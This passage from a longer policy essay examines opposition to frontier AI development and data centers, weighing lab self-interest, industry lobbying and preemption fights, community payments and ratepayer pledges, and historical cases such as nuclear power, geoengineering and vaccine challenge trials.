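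Many employees leaving at once would put more pressure on a laboratory than individual resignations. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days. No outside opponent has forced a laboratory to reverse a decision so quickly, but the employees were defending a leader known for rapid expansion, and many of them owned valuable shares in the company.

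Workers at rival laboratories also face a prisoner's dilemma, because those who refuse a task may see a competitor accept it. Google and OpenAI employees tried to get around this in an earlier joint letter on military AI. They wrote that pressure to compete works "if none of us know where the others stand" (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). If AI automates AI research, as "Pacing the Frontier" expects, laboratories will need these employees less, so any threat to leave is probably strongest now.

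When a recruit chooses Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei asks her to tell the companies she turned down, and he says they soon take an interest in that practice. This is plausible when the practice is easy to adopt, but a rival is much less likely to give up months of progress to please a few recruits.

PauseAI mostly holds lawful demonstrations, including protests in 13 countries before an AI summit in May 2024. Stop AI practices civil disobedience, and police have arrested members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. Their trial drew some publicity in November 2025, when the San Francisco Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena on stage. There is no sign that any of these protests delayed a model.

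### The charge of self-interest

Many critics doubt that laboratories want safety rules for the reasons they give. A large company may welcome regulation that its smaller rivals can't afford. If a safety audit costs $10 million, Anthropic can easily pay for it, but a start-up with $20 million may have to close. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies in this way. It adds that METR, the evaluator Amodei suggested, has ties to Anthropic through a funder, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

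Amodei replies that his law would apply only to frontier companies. A waiting period also differs from an audit fee because it delays the company with the strongest model and gives others time to catch up. These points address the worry about start-ups fairly well, but not the one about companies close behind. If the law stopped everyone at the same threshold, it could preserve the current ranking. Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning. He agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, and concludes that the industry shouldn't regulate itself.

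A company's lobbying is better evidence of its motives than its essays are. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote in a post reprinted by Common Dreams that Anthropic had supported exactly one federal bill. The industry had drafted the bill, which would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block dangerous models. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill applied only where 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake. Amodei now opposes broad preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, and promises to make stronger legislation a priority. Bullock's suspicion is reasonable until Anthropic lobbies for a bill that would slow its own work.

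Critics also say that talk of catastrophe advertises the product, because a model that could take over the internet also sounds capable of ordinary business work. Quartz wrote that an earlier Amodei essay on the dangers of AI "reads as a positioning statement". Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suspects that companies had found an expensive race to be a poor sales pitch. Musk's record also invites cynicism, since he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause and launched his own AI company that July.

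The charge that warnings about AI are advertising fits companies better than campaigners. Eliezer Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence years before companies sold chatbots, and PauseAI sells nothing. Some former employees have also spoken out at financial risk to themselves. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. A warning can also be good advertising and still be true, so the second premise would need an answer even if every chief executive were insincere.

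Sincere campaigners may still help the companies by accident. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think regulators can't reliably tell which models will prove dangerous. They fear Amodei's proposal could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". For people who firmly hold the second premise, this risk is a stronger reason to prefer a halt than any doubt about Amodei's motives.

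### Campaigners against present harms

Some strong critics of the industry also distrust the safety movement. After the 2023 letter, the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell objected that it focused on hypothetical dangers. They wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data and the concentration of power. They also thought talk of superhuman machines made the companies seem more impressive than they were.

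Part of the dispute is over whether warnings about existential risk distract from AI's present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments can't show whether the same is true of legislators, who have limited time for hearings and bills.

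AI safety campaigners and campaigners against AI's present harms need different laws. Safety campaigners need limits on training frontier models, which don't help someone a hiring program has already rejected unfairly. The other group needs measures such as audits of hiring programs, which don't slow frontier development. Both can agree on company liability, whistleblower protection and less secrecy. Safety campaigners have sought the other group's support on these issues, most visibly in the joint declaration that the Future of Life Institute arranged with unions and faith groups.

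### Violence and the fear of it

A person who believes that a company is about to kill everyone might conclude that violence against it is justified. Stop AI has had to deal with this risk among its own members. One of its leaders said that a co-founder punched him in late 2025 during a disagreement about the organization. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Stop AI warned OpenAI and the police that he might attack the company, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

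Even the threat of violence lets companies treat critics as a security problem and makes politicians warier of meeting them. Studies of other movements have found mixed public reactions to extreme tactics. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff found in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) that extreme protests, such as blocking roads or damaging property, reduced support for a cause because people identified less with the protesters. In a later study with Brent Simpson, Feinberg and Willer found that a radical group's tactics can raise support for a moderate group in the same movement, because the moderate group looks reasonable by comparison.

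That benefit depends on people being able to tell the groups apart. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and protest at some of the same offices, so an attack by a member of either would probably hurt both.

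## The case for building, and how its backers answer the opposition

Safety campaigners want to slow AI down because it could kill people. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is one of the biggest investors in AI start-ups, thinks the delay would itself cause deaths. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but was stopped from existing.

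### Cures and economic growth

Cancer, for example, kills about ten million people a year worldwide. If AI eventually leads to treatments that save a tenth of them, each year of delay means about a million more deaths. AI has already sped up some biology. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of proteins, which can take months or years to work out in a laboratory. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei predicted that more powerful AI could produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

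Opponents can reply that AlphaFold is a specialized program that needed far less compute than a frontier model, so patients could have the medicine without a race to build frontier models. Builders answer that a general model can also read the literature, plan experiments and analyze the results. That's a fair answer, though new drugs would still have to go through clinical trials. It's also possible to expect these cures and still want the industry to slow down, as Amodei does.

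The evidence on productivity is more direct. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied more than 5,000 customer support workers and found that those with an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues an hour. The least experienced improved most. Gains like this matter because growth compounds. If AI raised annual growth from 2% to 3%, the economy after 25 years would be 28% larger than if growth had stayed at 2%. There would be more to share, though the economic left could still object to how it was divided.

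### Local jobs and tax revenue

Garman (2026), in *The race our nation can't afford to lose*, compares data centers to the interstate highways, which taxpayers paid for, and says that this time "private industry is picking up the tab". Companies do pay for the construction, but this claim leaves out the tax breaks they receive.

Local officials often want data centers because the centers pay taxes and need few services. Unlike new housing, they don't bring children who need schools. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centers, has estimated that they pay $26 in tax for every dollar of county services they use. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce estimates that a 50-megawatt data center adds nearly $700 million a year to its state's economic output and supports more than 5,200 jobs during construction, according to Asianet Newsable. Much of that output may be profit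 for shareholders who live elsewhere, so the figure overstates what residents receive.

El Paso, Texas, is a harder case for backers than Loudoun. Lawyers for a company called Wurldwide, which turned out to be Meta, told officials that it would take its data center elsewhere without a large tax break. El Paso agreed to waive 80% of the property tax for 35 years. The waiver was then projected to be worth $550 million, or $11 million for each of the 50 jobs Meta has to create and maintain. The Texas Tribune's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in local taxes* (2026) found 53 such agreements across the state, covering 34 data centers. The agreements guarantee 465 jobs in total, and about half guarantee none, although the companies say they expect to create many hundreds more.

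El Paso still expects $16.7 million a year from Meta. The city is better off with a fifth of the tax than with none if Meta would otherwise have gone elsewhere, but if Meta would have come anyway, the city gave up the other four-fifths for nothing. Only Meta knew whether it would have come without the tax break, and it had an incentive to sound ready to leave. Hundreds of residents packed a council meeting in June 2026 when the city considered backing out of the deal.

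Business groups also warn that a moratorium deters companies that have nothing to do with AI. "Capital flows where it is wanted and stays where it's welcome," Gary Salamido, president of the North Carolina Chamber, told Carolina Journal.

### The race with China

The Trump administration's main argument for building is national power. *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the country to "Build, Baby, Build!" Garman expects AI to support defense systems, intelligence analysis and cyber defense, and says that the countries leading in AI will shape the technology. He warns that the United States "could be writing its own losing ticket to this race", with more than 100 local moratoria under consideration.

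Safety campaigners, like builders, expect that if only one country stops developing frontier AI, it will fall behind, so most of them want a treaty. Builders doubt that China would comply with one and conclude that the United States should develop AI faster.

The risk of losing ground to China is a serious objection to a national moratorium, but a much weaker one to a single town's refusal. Two Republican legislators in North Carolina, David Willis and Jeff McNeely, wrote that a data center their state turned away would go somewhere else, "Maybe Virginia. Maybe overseas." If it went to Virginia, North Carolina would lose tax revenue, but the United States would not lose any ground to China.

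Garman also claims that foreign governments are spreading misinformation about data centers to slow American construction. Disinformation researchers say such claims exaggerate the foreign role in a movement with supporters in nearly every state, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon vows US$1 billion for data centre towns, decries ‘myths’*. Garman makes a stronger case on water, saying that Amazon's average data center uses less than 13,000 gallons a day, about as much as 42 households. But a dry county can't determine from a company-wide average how much water one very large site would use.

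### Overriding state laws

Technology companies would rather follow one national law than 50 state laws. As an example of conflicting rules, Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argues that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses, which might withdraw from some states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

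In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the year's main budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied it to federal broadband money. He then negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. She abandoned the compromise, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. That autumn, Republican leaders tried again to pass a moratorium, this time through the annual defense bill, and failed.

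President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. An executive order can't cancel a state law, because that normally takes an act of Congress or a rule that Congress has authorized, but lawsuits and lost funding can make a law expensive for a state to keep.

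Colorado is the closest this approach has come to success. The state's 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination when companies use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason, because legislators had already postponed the act in 2025 after businesses complained. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

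The administration kept pressing in other ways. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The center replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

Congress came closer to a deal over a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported their proposal in June. The resulting FRONTIER Act would stop states for three years from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI. Even this narrower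 version has critics in both parties, including Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

The November elections made a deal on the industry's terms much less likely. On November 19 Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws. Companies would still face stricter rules in some states, which they wanted to avoid. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono 2026), a Cato Institute article that favors light regulation, points out that any bill must also survive Trump's veto. Each party can therefore block the other's version, and a deadlock leaves state laws in force. But the task force and the executive order remain, as *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes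 For Companies* (Jones Walker 2026) notes, so the administration can keep suing states.

Preemption has therefore mostly failed so far, and the industry has lost some goodwill by pursuing it. In a December 2025 poll for Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026), 57% of voters thought states should be able to pass their own AI laws and 24% disagreed. The group campaigns against big technology companies, but the near-unanimous Senate vote is consistent with its result. Preemption would also do little about data centers. In his order, Trump told officials drafting a national AI law to leave state rules on data center infrastructure alone, apart from general permitting reforms, so a company could still lose a zoning vote even if preemption succeeded.

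### Paying the neighbors

Companies have had more freedom to offer money. In October 2026 Amazon promised more than $1 billion over five years to communities that host its data centers, on top of its existing programs. The money will pay for associate's degrees, training in skilled trades, and grants for insulation and heat pumps that Amazon says could save a household up to $700 a year. Google says its spending on local programs in communities with data centers will reach $1 billion by the end of 2027.

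Google has also promised to pay full property tax on the land and buildings of all its new data center campuses, according to the Associated Press's *AI data centers turn politically toxic as tech giants court skeptical communities* (2026). That promise may be worth more to a county than any fund. But a county can still exempt the computers, which make up most of an AI data center's value.

Some offers are tied to a particular site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon promises to spend $1 billion on communities* describes a developer that offered 4,500 households $10,000 checks if its 1,300-acre project wins approval, and a $110 million package for a site in Maryland. In Louisiana, Amazon agreed to spend up to $400 million on water infrastructure, GeekWire reports, and gave $250,000 to a community fund. Google's plan for a $17 billion campus in Columbia County, Georgia, includes $1 million for electricians'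 apprenticeships, which also helps Google keep the building trades' support.

None of this is expensive for the companies. Amazon's fund comes to about $200 million a year, around 0.1% of its capital spending for 2026. The checks would cost the developer $45 million, less than 0.5% of a $10 billion data center.

It's less clear that payments change minds. In a Swiss study published in 1997, *The Cost of Price Incentives*, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste storage site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only 25% did when they were also offered compensation. Many had apparently been willing to accept the waste as a public duty, and the offer of money made it a transaction. Americans may feel no such duty toward Amazon, so payment might do less harm in the US, but critics already call the offers bribes. Sam Burleigh, who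 is fighting a possible Amazon-backed project in rural Pennsylvania, called the company's commitments "propaganda" in an interview with the Associated Press.

Amazon made its pledge a month before the November elections, too late for anyone to have received much money by then. Almost every local ballot measure on data centers went against the industry, which suggests that promises alone weren't enough. President Trump thinks money can work. In October he urged companies to pay communities a "dividend" and wrote, "MAKE DEALS, and get them built!!!"

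### Promises about electricity bills

In March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They promised to do five things:

- build, bring or buy new power for their data centers and pay its full cost;
- pay for the grid upgrades those data centers need;
- pay for that power and equipment whether or not they use it;
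- hire and train local people;
- make backup generators available during shortages where possible.

The third promise addresses a real risk to other customers. If a utility builds a $2 billion power plant for a data center that closes after five years, it may recover the rest of the cost from them unless the data center has signed a long contract.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, overstated the pledge's effect when he told Trump that it "solves the problem the people were worried about" (White House, *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down*, 2026). The pledge is nonbinding, and Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* found no penalty for breaking it. A company can also pay all of its own costs and still raise its neighbors' bills by pushing up the wholesale price of power. McLaughlin, Kearney and Renshaw report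 in *Trump set to expand power cost pledge on data centers* that prices in PJM's annual power auction reached a record in July.

That month the White House added 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 developers to the pledge, according to MeriTalk's *White House Expands Pledge to Protect Consumers From AI Data Center Growth*. The governors promised only to apply it "to the greatest extent possible in our respective positions". One of them, Greg Abbott of Texas, paused new grid connections for data centers a few weeks later, so the pledge evidently hadn't settled his concerns about the grid.

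Contracts offer households better protection. In Indiana, the utility NIPSCO set up a separate company to supply Amazon's data centers. NIPSCO says its existing customers won't bear the cost of supplying them, even if Amazon leaves early, and will receive about $1 billion in bill credits over 15 years, Power Magazine reports. The White House claims similar savings in several other states, though most of its figures are projections by companies with a stake in the deals.

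A company can avoid much of the problem by generating its own power. The developer Crusoe is running a 900-megawatt campus in Abilene, Texas, entirely on its own gas generators and batteries, according to a White House release that EIN Presswire published as *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers*. The campus doesn't compete for grid power and can open without waiting years for a connection. But the builder has to buy generators as well as fuel, and neighbors may object to air pollution instead of higher electricity bills.

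These promises cost companies far more than community funds do. In Lexington Institute's *Shannon Kellogg Full Transcript 7.31.26* (2026), Amazon says it spent $1.8 billion in 2025 on grid equipment, network upgrades and water utilities. Some of that paid for equipment its data centers needed anyway, so opposition doesn't account for all of the spending. Stephanie Aliaga of JPMorgan Asset Management expects tougher terms to raise costs and lengthen negotiations, but also drive out speculative developers. The richest builders could therefore benefit from the terms opponents impose.

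### Supporting a milder rule

A company that expects some regulation can try to write it, as OpenAI did in California. Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter bill on children and companion chatbots, which was sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, responded by filing a ballot initiative to bring back the restrictions, and OpenAI filed a competing one.

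Ballot initiatives are risky for companies in California because legislators usually can't amend them without voter approval. In January 2026 the two sides agreed on a joint measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Other child safety groups signed an open letter against it, arguing that it would shield AI companies from liability and weaken age checks. The sponsors put the initiative on hold in February and turned to the legislature.

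They founded the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition to support that effort. OpenAI pledged $10 million and was its only funder as of April. In March the coalition asked child safety groups to endorse its priorities, which The San Francisco Standard described as "vague but fairly uncontroversial". Some of the groups said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved, and at least two left when they found out.

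OpenAI's strategy succeeded in turning its best-known opponent on the issue into a partner, and the company no longer faced a campaign for Steyer's original measure. The $10 million equaled about two hours of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The secrecy did OpenAI more harm than the expense, because groups that feel deceived will be warier of its next proposal. A milder rule can still protect children, and parents may prefer it to another veto, but legislators who have passed one child safety law have less reason to take up a stricter one.

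### Suing towns

Developers are also suing towns and have begun to win, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (August 2026).

The clearest example is in Saline Township, Michigan, the site of the $7 billion project on farmland. The township board refused to rezone the land in September 2025, and the developer, Related Digital, sued. Michigan law restricts a town's power to ban a land use entirely when there is a demonstrated need for it. The township settled within weeks and let the project go ahead. In return, the developer agreed to pay about $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's cost, for fire services, farmland preservation and a community fund.

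A small town has good reason to settle even if it might win, because a long case could use up much of its budget. Its chances in court depend heavily on state law. In 2001 Pennsylvania's highest court struck down a township's one-year freeze on new subdivisions, ruling that the state had never given townships that power. In 2002, however, the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation under the federal Constitution. Developers are therefore likely to do better by arguing that a town exceeded its powers under state law than by claiming that a pause took their property.

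Legal fees are trivial compared with the price of a data center, but a developer may lose its customer during a long delay. Suing therefore helps when the town settles quickly, as Saline Township did. A city with its own lawyers and an angry electorate can fight for years. Even a developer who wins still needs power from a utility and permits from the state, and the same residents can object to those too.

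## Whether opposition can beat strong incentives: the arguments and past technologies

Many people doubt that politics can slow a technology that companies badly want to build, though residents, unions and safety campaigners all assume it can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology makes possible. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Google DeepMind, has described a version of this idea based on competition, in which a country can refuse a technology that brings wealth or military strength but then loses ground to countries that accept it. On this view, the public may influence who builds frontier AI, and perhaps delay it a little, but someone will still build it.

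### The case that opposition can work

Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks history shows that strong incentives can be resisted. From the 1970s to the 2000s, US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Almost nobody has tried to edit the genes of babies, although a country might gain from it, and China imprisoned the scientist who did. Countries came to similar conclusions and enforced their own rules without a world government. Grace also asks why people who accept that money can speed up a technology doubt that removing money would slow it down. Opponents don't need to stop AI forever if a long delay would give them most of what they want.

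Critics reply that each of her examples is an easier case than AI in some way. The danger of a nuclear meltdown is easy to understand, and hardly anyone lost income by giving up gene-edited babies. Stopping superintelligence would require several countries to accept large economic losses at the same time to avoid a danger that some experts dismiss.

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral disgust could hold back AI development in ways regulation can't. People shun those they consider evil and anyone who deals with them. If AI research came to seem as shameful as arms dealing, many researchers would move to other well-paid programming jobs. Investors would sell their shares, suppliers would drop AI companies as customers, and legislators would find a ban easy to pass because voters would already want one. Miller expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted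 violence to provoke this disgust.

He is more convincing about staff than about money. AI researchers are used to being admired and can easily find other work. But *The Price of Sin* (Hong and Kacperczyk, 2009) found that when pension funds and universities avoided tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares, other investors held them and earned higher returns. Stigma made capital more expensive for those companies, but they could still raise it. Investors showed little disgust at AI in November 2026, when Anthropic's share sale set a record.

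Professional self-interest could also slow AI, even without moral outrage. Lawyers, doctors and accountants are well organized and politically active. As models take over their work, these professionals could press for rules that reserve it for licensed people. Illinois went some way toward this in 2025, when it barred companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000. Officials might not need new laws, because they can stretch old ones, as a federal health agency did when it halted evictions in 2020.

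Skeptics answer that a lawyer who loses work to AI still gains from cheaper medicine and accounting, so she may not fight very hard. They add that a national slowdown would need Congress, the president, the courts and the agencies to go along, while the industry needs only one of them on its side to block it. The Supreme Court, for example, ended the eviction halt within a year. Protecting particular professions from AI also has a limited effect on frontier development. A model that can't offer therapy in Illinois can still write software there, so its maker loses some customers but can train the next model as before.

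### Nuclear power

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes a search for past cases in which someone could have gained from a technology but held back because of harms to others. Because the search was for successful resistance, the cases are useful for learning how opposition works, but not for estimating how often it succeeds.

The American movement against nuclear power started with local disputes much like those over data centers. In 1964 a utility abandoned a planned reactor at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, after residents protested. Local campaigns grew into national organizations, but they never won a national ban, even after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) argues that regulation stopped construction instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept tightening its safety rules, sometimes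 when plants were already half built, until new reactors cost too much. American builders have finished only two reactors started after 1978, both in Georgia.

To estimate what the country gave up, AI Impacts supposed that cheaper reactors replaced coal for a fifth of US electricity, or about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Saving $20 on each would come to $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would save up to 20,000 lives a year. Both figures are too high for today. Natural gas has already taken over much of coal's share, and replacing gas with nuclear power would save almost no money. Lucas Henneman and colleagues (2023) attributed about 1,600 American deaths to pollution from coal plants in 2020, down from an average of 43,000 a year between 1999 and 2007, so the loss of life was probably very large for decades before falling.

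AI Impacts also overstates the rise in construction costs. It says reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 figures for 75 American reactors show that average costs slightly more than tripled. Adjusted for inflation and excluding interest, they rose from about $1,300 per kilowatt for reactors begun in 1966–67 to about $4,400 for those begun in 1976–77. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that individual plants varied widely, from $600–900 per kilowatt for some early ones to $11,000 for the most expensive late one. A ninefold rise is therefore possible only if one compares cheap early plants with expensive late ones.

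Researchers also disagree about how much of the rise in nuclear construction costs regulators caused. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) traced over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Safety rules can raise those costs too, for example by making a crew wait while engineers redo a design, so the finding doesn't rule out regulation as a cause. There is also disagreement about whether the rules were excessive. Critics dispute the assumption that even a tiny dose of radiation adds some risk. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) challenges those critics.

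Another explanation is that utilities stopped needing so many new plants. Electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made long projects more expensive. Utilities eventually canceled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, the years leading up to the Three Mile Island accident. Opponents and regulators probably hurt the industry a lot, but its customers were already losing interest. AI companies' customers, by contrast, were still increasing their spending in 2026.

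Germany is a clearer case of political choice. Its movement also began with a local dispute, at Wyhl in the 1970s, and later helped create the Green Party. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, mass protests led Angela Merkel's government to close reactors that were working well. The last ones shut in April 2023. A 2019 working paper by Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, which AI Impacts used, estimated that closing the first half of the reactors caused 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The version published in 2022 put the total cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, mostly from such deaths. Italy gave up nuclear power earlier. It held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster, closed its four plants by 1990, and voted by 94% against a revival in 2011.

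Resistance to nuclear power in the United States has lasted about half a century and is now weakening. Heinberg (2026), in *Small Modular Nuclear Reactors are a Dead End*, opposes the industry's new small reactors but concedes that far more Americans approve of nuclear power than a decade or two ago. Data centers are part of the reason for the revival. *The axis of US decline*, a commentary hostile to both movements, cites a JPMorgan report that data centers' demand for electricity has improved the business case for small reactors.

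### Geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, most likely by spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and prevent $1–10 trillion a year in damage by the middle of the century. One large country acting alone might gain only about $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to other countries.

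Climate scientists were the most important opponents. They worried about shifts in rainfall and about giving governments an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. For decades even publishing on the subject was taboo, and only one or two papers appeared each year. In 2006 the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen called for research, and by 2009 scientists were publishing more than 50 a year. Small campaign groups then fought outdoor experiments. In 2011 British researchers planned to spray a little water from a balloon through a kilometer-long hose. Their funder postponed the test, saying they had done too little to consult the public, and they canceled it the next year. A Harvard team wanted to test equipment over northern Sweden in 2021, but the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected. Harvard ended the project in 2024 without a flight.

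Blocking experiments also helped opponents because governments won't use a technology that nobody has shown to be safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. This argument is still persuasive. Scientists objected in 2026 that there had been "no rigorous modelling assessment" of different ways to use the technology (CleanTechnica, 2026). The complaint is strange, because an international project has compared climate models on this question since 2011, but there is certainly little outdoor evidence.

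The taboo on solar geoengineering has been fading as the planet warms. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes broader interest but still limited research. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) reported that scientists, business leaders and some environmentalists were calling for tests. In 2025, a British government agency committed about £57 million to a program that includes small outdoor experiments.

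Geoengineering is weaker evidence for Grace's argument than the trillions of dollars at stake suggest. It would take effect within months or a few years, so a government loses little by waiting until warming gets worse. Nobody can charge people for cooling the planet, either. Opposition has clearly held back research, but it has not yet had to stop a government or company that was determined to go ahead.

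### Human challenge trials

Researchers usually test a vaccine by giving it to thousands of people and seeing how many fall ill. In a human challenge trial, they infect vaccinated volunteers on purpose, which can shorten the test from many months to two. Supporters wanted challenge trials for COVID-19 in 2020, and 38,000 people offered to take part. Researchers didn't infect the first volunteers until March 2021, after regulators had authorized several vaccines.

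AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that faster challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and either 20,000 or about 100,000 lives, depending on the method. It explains the delay by the incentives of ethics committees, which get the blame when an approved study harms someone but almost none of the credit when a study succeeds. Congress set up these committees in 1974 after several scandals, including a study in Tuskegee, Alabama, that left Black men with syphilis untreated. The committees have approved challenge trials for dozens of diseases, but researchers start only about 30 a year, or 2% of all trials on infectious diseases, according to PharmaVoice.

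The two-month estimate depends on everything being ready by July 2020. Researchers first had to manufacture a safe supply of the virus and work out the right dose, which by AI Impacts' own account takes at least eight months. If they had started in March 2020, they would have been ready in November, when the ordinary trials produced their results. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, finds that the US government did have a laboratory make the virus, but it wasn't ready until after the first vaccines were authorized. Meanwhile, more than $18 billion in federal money sped up the usual process, and the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials finished quickly. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans for challenge trials.

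More urgent preparation might have saved one to eight months, according to a study cited in the Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials*. But the committees can't have blocked trials that the leading companies never proposed. The case is good evidence that caution makes challenge trials rare in normal times, but not that it cost trillions in 2020.

### When opposition fails or moves production

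AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists genetically modified crops as a possible success for opponents in some countries. Opponents did win in Europe, where the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In 2015 it let member countries ban growing them, and most did. European farmers today grow almost none apart from one type of maize, mainly in Spain.

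But the area planted with modified crops worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019, with the United States, Brazil and Argentina planting the most. European farmers feed their animals millions of tons of imported soy a year, most of it modified. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina because so many Europeans rejected the technology. Opponents kept the crops out of European fields but had little effect on the total amount grown, and Europe lost much of the research.

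The Luddites were even less successful. From 1811, English textile workers broke machines that they blamed for low wages and unemployment. The government sent some 12,000 troops, made machine-breaking punishable by death and hanged more than a dozen men in York in 1813. The machines spread anyway. The Luddites had a real grievance, but most of them couldn't vote, and Parliament sided with the mill owners. American opponents of data centers can vote out a council, so they resemble the Luddites less than their critics suppose.

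### The conditions for success, applied to AI

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which summarizes these cases, identifies several conditions that help opponents. Its main caveat about its examples is that developers may not have been able to keep the gains. Much of nuclear power's value was cleaner air, which utilities can't charge for. A drug company would have earned more from an earlier vaccine, but far less than society would have gained. AI companies charge their customers directly, and investors have backed them because they believe the leaders will keep much of the value, so this condition weighs strongly against AI's opponents.

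Visible facilities help opponents because residents know where to protest and officials know what to refuse. Nobody can build a reactor secretly, and a frontier data center is just as hard to hide. But a reactor has one purpose, whereas AI Impacts notes that a data center training AI may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine. Visibility therefore helps opponents much more in stopping a building than in controlling what runs inside it. To check that, an inspector would need access to the company's chips or records.

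Opponents also benefit when the officials who decide are blamed for harm but get no credit for gains. A county commissioner is in roughly this position, because voters may punish her for higher electricity bills but won't give her credit for better AI models. She can, however, claim credit for tax revenue. But no American agency has to approve the training of a frontier model, so no official risks blame for allowing it. This could change under a law like the one Dario Amodei proposed in November.

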